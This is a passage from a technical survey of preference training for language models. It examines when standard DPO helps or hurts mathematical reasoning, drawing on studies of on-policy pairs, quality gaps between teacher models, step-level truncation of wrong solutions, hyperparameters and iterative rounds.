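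On prompts unlike the training data, the two pushes swapped roles. Early in training, the upward push moved the model towards its eventual answers and the downward push moved it away. Later, the reverse was true. Wang and colleagues then removed whichever push was working against the eventual answers:

- **No downward push early.** They trained on the chosen answers alone, for up to 3,000 steps with Pythia-2.8B and 120 steps with Qwen3-1.7B.
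- **No upward push late.** They took ordinary DPO models at step 6,000 and step 180 respectively, and continued by only pushing rejected answers down.

Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval. Training on the chosen answers alone should have kept them likely, but it produced worse models than full DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effects of training on chosen and rejected answers usefully limit each other, much as regularization does.

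They also tried shifting gradually from one push to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the part of the loss that raises the likelihood of chosen answers, $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ is the part that lowers the likelihood of rejected ones, and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Standard DPO keeps $\lambda_t$ at 0.5. Across several alternative schedules, Qwen3-1.7B had win rates of 83.6 to 87.9 percent against its SFT version, compared with 72.1 percent for DPO. Llama 3 8B had win rates of 69.5 to 77.5 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for DPO.

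The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The schedules selected for these models also start with no downward push and move towards no upward push, and each of these conditions lowered win rates when tested separately. Unlike the separate tests, however, the schedules double the weight of the remaining push and combine both phases in one run. The order and strength of the pushes may therefore matter more than having both at every step.

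For Llama 3 8B, the selected schedule completely removed the upward push on the likelihood of chosen answers by step 60. If keeping those answers likely were essential throughout training, this schedule should have performed poorly. But Wang and colleagues also selected the checkpoint by its validation win rate, so the best model may come from before step 60. They also did not correct the win rates for answer length, and none of these DPO tests involved mathematics.

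### Measurements that would settle the question

A direct test would follow three quantities through training, on problems outside the training data:

- **Accuracy over many attempts.** The benchmark's usual decoding settings show what a user would get, and repeated attempts reduce the noise.
- **The total probability of correct answers.** This is the share of correct solutions when the model samples from its full distribution at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens.
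- **The likelihood of held-out correct solutions.** The set should stay fixed during training and include solutions from both the starting model and other sources.

The last two measurements can separate lost ability from changed wording when the solutions come from the starting model. The exact formula given earlier splits the average change in log-likelihood of correct solutions into one part that depends on accuracy and one that depends on wording. Sampling gives an estimate of the accuracy part, and subtracting it from the measured total change gives the wording part.

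Suppose the chance of solving a problem falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the starting model's correct solutions lose 12 units of log-likelihood on average. The lost accuracy explains only 0.22 of those units. The other 11.8 come from changes in how the model writes correct solutions. Even a fall from 50 to 5 percent would explain only 2.3 units. A large decline on the model's own correct solutions therefore mostly reflects a change in wording, whether or not accuracy suffers. That change could still contribute to the lost accuracy by leading to more mistakes, so the measurements need to be repeated during training.

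A causal test must also rule out drift from the reference model. Researchers could tune the learning rate separately for DPO with and without an NLL term, then compare checkpoints that have moved equally far from that model. If the version with the term were still more accurate, reduced drift could not explain its advantage. They could also add SFT on correct solutions to unrelated problems as a control, to separate the effect of likelihood from that of imitation.

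Existing studies cover parts of this test. Shi and colleagues tracked held-out likelihood, variety and performance in the same runs, but on chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged mathematics accuracy over 50 solutions per problem. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their scores measure accuracy under those settings rather than over the model's full distribution.

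Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of $n$ attempts succeeded. DPO raised the share of problems solved when $n$ was small, but with more than 16 attempts, the models before and after DPO performed about equally on both GSM8K and MATH. DPO had therefore made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve occasionally, but had enabled it to solve few new problems.

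*Sequent-Prover* found much the same on logic problems. DPO and SFT solved almost identical sets of problems, and DPO's most consistent gains were in reliability. At 27B, DPO raised the rate of verified correct solutions by 4.6 points over SFT. A single attempt per problem would have measured part of that gain, but could not have shown whether the model had learned to solve new problems or solved the same ones more reliably.

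## When standard DPO improves reasoning

DPO clearly helped in some of the experiments above, including those of Oh and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues. Successful runs often share several features, such as preference pairs written by the model itself and a carefully chosen learning rate, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative, but some of the best-known recent ones used a variant of the DPO loss.

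### Pairs from the model being trained

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 percent of attempts, makes one habitual mistake in 50 percent and makes other mistakes in the rest. If DPO eliminates the habitual mistake and the other solutions gain its probability in proportion to their own, accuracy doubles to 80 percent. If the rejected solution instead contains another model's mistake, which this model makes once in a thousand attempts, eliminating it can add at most 0.1 percentage points. Training against such an unlikely solution can also make correct solutions less likely.

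*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, in the extreme case where training could adjust each answer's probability separately, an answer that appears in no pair would get no gradient. The model would therefore keep making any mistake missing from the data. Real networks generalize between similar solutions, so this limit is less strict in practice.

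Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when it helps to train on fresh samples from the current model. They trained models with PPO and other reinforcement learning algorithms, keeping the size of each update fixed but varying how many samples they drew at once. When they drew many, later updates used samples from an outdated version of the model. In one task, the reward favored very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, and fresher samples gave better results. In another, the reward favored responses of average length, and freshness made little difference.

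They then compared offline DPO with a version that sampled responses from the current model and used a learned reward model to pair better ones with worse ones. The on-policy version learned faster and reached a better result when the best responses were initially unlikely. None of these tasks involved mathematics. If the pattern carries over, on-policy sampling should matter most on problems the model rarely solves, though sampling on those problems also yields few correct solutions to use as chosen responses.

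The closest comparison in mathematics is the Baichuan2 experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which the model's own correct solutions helped more consistently than its own wrong ones. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found a similar benefit with SFT. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on one correct solution per problem, written either by much stronger models (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) or by a fine-tuned copy of the 7B model. Accuracy was consistently more than one point higher with the self-written solutions. These solutions were also more likely under the base model, so Setlur and colleagues suggest that the model had less need to memorize them.

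Standard DPO can lower accuracy even with on-policy pairs, as it did when Pan and colleagues trained a 7B model on pairs it had written itself. Several models described below improved on other models' pairs, so on-policy pairs are not necessary for improvement. Xiong and colleagues got slightly lower accuracy when they drew every solution from the newest model, so the freshest data is not always best.

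### A starting model that has learned from correct solutions

Once a model predicts correct solutions well, their gradients become small, so further SFT changes the model little. The model may still make mistakes, which only DPO's rejected solutions address directly. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such a plateau. The number of words like "wait" and "hmm" in a model's reasoning rose early in SFT and then leveled off. Preference training raised it again, and accuracy also increased.

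DPO can improve a model even when the chosen answers are too weak to be worth imitating. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept only the UltraFeedback responses written by models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then used them to train two Llama models that had already been through post-training.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
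| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 39.6 | 34.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.7 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |

Only the 3B model's gain on MATH is clearly larger than sampling error, but SFT on the same answers substantially lowered accuracy in all four cases. Geng and colleagues used the length-normalized DPO loss throughout, as the Tülu 3 developers had, so these results do not directly show how the standard loss would perform.

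These experiments compare training methods on a model that is already well trained, without varying how well trained it is. Xiong and colleagues did vary this, and plain DPO improved both their fully trained model and the one with only 100 steps of SFT. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, DPO produced a less accurate model on mathematics when it followed SFT on the chosen solutions. Qwen2-7B-SFT collapsed despite its high initial accuracy. Starting from a saturated model explains why DPO can add something that SFT cannot, but it doesn't prevent DPO from reducing accuracy.

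### A clear difference in quality

Geng and colleagues propose that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than how good either one is. To test this, they replaced Tülu 3's preference data, which relied on large models and GPT-4o's ratings, with pairs of answers from small models. In each pair, they always chose the larger model's answer, even when it was wrong. They used these pairs to train the 8B Tülu 3 model that had gone through SFT only.

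| Chosen over rejected | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average of eleven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The GSM8K scores support the hypothesis best. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves only 66.2 percent of the problems, ten points less than the model it helped to improve. The MATH scores are weaker evidence, because all three models that wrote chosen answers score higher than the Tülu model did, with Qwen 2.5 3B at 63.1 percent. Geng and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 in reporting the best of five random seeds for their best dataset.

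#### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that labels points by which side of a plane they fall on. The correct rule, the model in training and the two teachers are each represented by a direction, and a smaller angle to the correct direction means a more accurate classifier. For a simplified preference loss, each point's update is proportional to the stronger teacher's label minus the weaker teacher's, so points on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. On average, the model moves along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's.

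Suppose the model's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct one, and the teachers' cosines are 0.5 and 0.3. The model is then right 79.5 percent of the time and the teachers 66.7 and 59.7 percent. The difference between the teachers still has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. It also contains both teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are usually almost at right angles to the model's own errors, so they do little harm at first. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, adding a multiple of the difference to the model gives:

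| Multiple added | Cosine with the correct direction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 79.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.802 | 79.6 |
| 0.11 | 0.800 | 79.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.790 | 79.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.715 | 75.4 |

The model improves, returns to where it started and then gets worse as the teachers' errors accumulate. The example gives a reason to stop early, but its gain of 0.1 points is far too small to explain the gains on GSM8K. Language models presumably benefit from structure that this classifier lacks.

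#### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Average performance rose as the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers made little difference once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

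Two of the 21 datasets lowered performance. Both used the 72B model for the chosen answers and the 14B or 32B model for the rejected ones, and both chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairing the 32B model with the 14B one did not lower performance. The chosen and rejected answers in the two harmful datasets may also have been unusually similar, and high similarity, as measured by the CHES score, is associated with falling likelihood.

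Tajwar and colleagues also connect the likelihood of chosen answers to how much the chosen and rejected answers differ. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from models of different ability, the likelihood of chosen answers rose and that of rejected answers fell. Both fell when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, though the two runs differ in model size as well as data. Yang and colleagues found that chosen answers became less likely when they trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, so distinct answers do not guarantee a rise.

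#### Use in reasoning models

*Olmo 3* applied this idea to models that write long chains of reasoning. For 200,000 prompts, including mathematics, coding and science problems, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, both in thinking mode. The developers deliberately used a very weak model for the rejected responses, after finding that further SFT on the 32B model's responses hurt performance. They also report that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. They call their method DPO, but the same institute used the length-normalized loss for Tülu 3, so the result is uncertain evidence about the standard loss.

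In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, which solves 91 percent of MATH500 problems, with a loss they describe simply as DPO. The training pairs came from two weaker models, with responses from s1-7B (80 percent) preferred over those from s1-3B (61 percent), and they did not check whether any of the answers were correct. Accuracy in mathematics rose about as much as it did with pairs of correct and incorrect DeepSeek-R1 solutions, whereas SFT on the s1-7B responses lowered it.

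They then kept s1-3B for the rejected responses and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, perhaps because the model was already strong there, but scores on science and coding problems rose steadily. The stronger models seem to have widened the gap in logical coherence between chosen and rejected responses. On an AI judge's five-point scale for whether each step follows from the last, the average gap grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

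Lee and colleagues also tested whether the final answer matters. They took Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems and paired them in four ways.

| Chosen over rejected | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0 (highest) | 57.3 |
| Correct over correct | Between the extremes | 56.7 |
| Incorrect over correct | Between the extremes | 56.6 |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9 (lowest) | 57.1 |

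The model scored about 71.1 percent in mathematics before training, so even training it to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones seemed to help. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer.

Under the DPO gradient formula, swapping the chosen and rejected solutions exactly reverses the first update. If the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions caused the gain, training on the reversed pairs should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose in both directions, so part of the gain probably has another source. It may come from checkpoint selection, since Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint shortly before each run converged. It may also be due to chance, since the results span only 1.1 points.

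In experiments by Geng and colleagues, reversing the preference did matter. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the opposite preference lowered the average to 63.2. The differences are small but in the expected directions.

A wide gap between the models that write the answers isn't enough for DPO to improve reasoning. UltraInteract's pairs had such a gap, but DPO on them lowered the accuracy of two SFT models.

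### A difference confined to the faulty step

Standard DPO lowers the probability of every step in a wrong solution, including the correct steps. Setlur and colleagues estimate each step's advantage, which is the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer, by having the model complete the solution many times from that point. The table shows an invented wrong solution, and its last column gives $e^{\text{advantage}/\beta}$ with $\beta$ at 0.1.

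| Step | Chance of success afterward | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | – | – |
| Sets up the equation | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Expands a bracket clumsily | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0 | −0.75 | 0.0006 |
| Solves the resulting equation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO can reproduce these weights without computing them directly. The proof requires that the two texts in each pair share all earlier steps and differ only in the next one, and that steps with higher advantages are suitably more likely to be chosen. Under these conditions, DPO has the same optimal model as a form of reinforcement learning that imitates each step in proportion to its weight. A step that correctly solves a wrong equation then doesn't count as a mistake, because the chance of success was already zero before that step.

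Their simpler, practical method finds the first step with the lowest chance of success and deletes everything after it from the rejected solution. Each step's score is the estimated chance that at least one of five completions from that step would succeed. A step from which the model succeeds 20 percent of the time therefore scores 67 percent, so the method picks out steps from which the model can hardly recover.

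They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and Llama 2 7B with SFT on synthetic problems, then compared ordinary and truncated pairs under the same DPO loss. The wrong solutions in both kinds of pairs came from the trained model. DPO on ordinary pairs did not improve on SFT and got worse as they added problems, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent the decline. Choosing pairs with the largest edit distance between the two solutions helped somewhat. Truncated pairs worked best, improving accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH as much as SFT alone would have with eight times as many synthetic problems.

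Under SFT, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. An eightfold gain in data would therefore remove only about 27 percent of the errors on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH.

The method also departs from the theorem because the early steps don't cancel: the rejected text still begins with the sound early steps, but the chosen text is a separate full solution. The method removes the text after the mistake, where shared tokens are most likely to lower the likelihood of a correct solution. This also shortens the rejected solution, which might reduce interference regardless of where the mistake is. Cutting wrong solutions at random points would help separate these effects.

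Other experiments support the general idea. Step-DPO avoided the large accuracy losses that Xu and colleagues saw with ordinary pairs, and Step-Controlled DPO beat ordinary pairs in all six comparisons. However, finding the faulty step takes many extra samples or a stronger model, and comparisons at equal numbers of problems leave out this extra work.

### Learning rate, β and early stopping

When labels are certain, the DPO loss always rewards a larger margin, so the training settings determine when the margin stops growing. For example, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model learned to use more headings rather than to use three. The average number rose from 5.9 to 81.1, and in some responses nearly every word became a heading.

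The first two rows below come closest to comparing settings on the same reasoning model. Both studies used MetaMath-Mistral-7B, but their preference pairs also differed.

| Study | Model | Learning rate | β | Change after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | −7.0 (GSM8K) |
| *Step-Controlled DPO*, ordinary pairs | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | +3.7 (GSM8K) |
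| Lee and colleagues, correct over incorrect | Nemotron-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 | +1.9 (mathematics average) |
| Xiong and colleagues, three rounds | Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | +6.4 (GSM8K) |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | +9.1 (average of seven) |
| Pan and colleagues | 7B Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – | −3.5 (AIME 2024) |

The learning rates that worked differ by a factor of 100, so no single rate is safe or unsafe for every model. Within one setup, the rate can still decide the outcome, as it did for Oh and colleagues. Geng and colleagues found in preliminary runs that lower rates than earlier work used generally did better, and they searched mostly between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

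Values of $\beta$ are harder to compare between studies. Geng and colleagues used 5 and 10, but their loss was length-normalized, so for a 700-token answer those values correspond to only about 0.007 and 0.014 in standard DPO. Values this small only weakly constrain a model to stay close to the reference model, and the low learning rate and short training may have done more to keep their models close to it.

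Developers can stop training early by choosing an earlier checkpoint or by making one pass through a smaller dataset. *Olmo 3* treats dataset size as a setting to tune for this reason. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from part of their 264,806 pairs than from all of them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps came within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500 on hard mathematics problems, and training on 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on those problems by up to 2.3 points. Selecting pairs by how well each step follows from the previous one gave the most consistent results. Without random subsets of the same sizes for comparison, it isn't clear how much of this came from choosing good pairs and how much from training less.

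Good settings can't rescue every dataset, as Setlur and colleagues found when they tuned $\beta$ on ordinary pairs.

### Fresh pairs after each round

After a round of DPO, the old rejected solutions may contain mistakes that the model no longer makes. Sampling new solutions finds its current mistakes, and resetting the reference model to the current model allows training to move it further from the original.

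*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that repeated rounds converge in a simplified model. The answer is a number, the reward is higher the closer it is to a target, and the model's answers follow a bell curve with initial variance $\sigma_0^2$. If every round reaches its optimum, the share of the initial error that remains after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

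With $\beta$ at 2 and $\sigma_0^2$ at 1, half the error remains after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. A single round with $\beta$ at 2/3 would also leave a quarter, so in this ideal case three rounds achieve no more than one round with a smaller $\beta$. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible answer. Real preference pairs cover only a few, so any advantage of fresh sampling over a smaller $\beta$ must come from covering answers that the first round missed.

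The paper also studies using the best of several samples as one side of each preference pair. The benefit is greatest when the model is far from the target, where this selection gives the loss more curvature and allows larger gradients. The gradient result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee faster learning.

In a test on chat prompts, the researchers replaced UltraFeedback's chosen answers with the model's own samples that a reward model scored highest. The resulting model beat standard DPO in 52.7 percent of comparisons. A second round with new samples beat the first in 52.1 percent and standard DPO in 58.6 percent. The two-round model also received more training, so the new samples may not account for all of its advantage.

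Pang and colleagues controlled for this better in mathematics, where two rounds of training beat a single round trained on twice as many pairs, but their loss included an NLL term. Xiong and colleagues' model kept improving over three rounds of plain DPO, but they did not compare it with a single long round on all the problems.

### Strength of evidence for each condition

The ratings below refer to standard DPO on reasoning tasks, so results from chat data or modified losses count for less.

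| Condition | Strength of evidence | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy pairs | Moderate. The controlled tests of Tajwar and colleagues did not involve mathematics, and the Baichuan2 results are mixed. | Pan and colleagues' 7B model lost accuracy on its own pairs. Lee and colleagues improved a model with other models' pairs. |
| Starting model well fitted to correct solutions | Weak. DPO can help where further SFT hurts, but few studies vary the starting model. | Qwen2-7B-SFT collapsed despite high initial accuracy. A Gemma model with little SFT improved. |
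| Clear difference in quality | Moderate. Geng and colleagues varied it widely, but with length-normalized DPO. | Pairs of 72B over 14B or 32B answers hurt. UltraInteract pairs hurt despite a wide gap between the models that wrote them. |
| Difference confined to the faulty step | Fairly strong. Setlur and colleagues changed the pairs and kept the loss, and other step-level methods agree. | Lin and Han's minimally corrected pairs brought almost no gain in mathematics. |
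| Suitable learning rate and β, with early stopping | Strong that settings can decide the outcome, weak for any particular value. | Tuning β did not rescue ordinary pairs for Setlur and colleagues. |
| Fresh pairs after each round | Moderate. The best-controlled mathematics result used an added NLL term. | Gains can stop when the model's solutions lose variety. |
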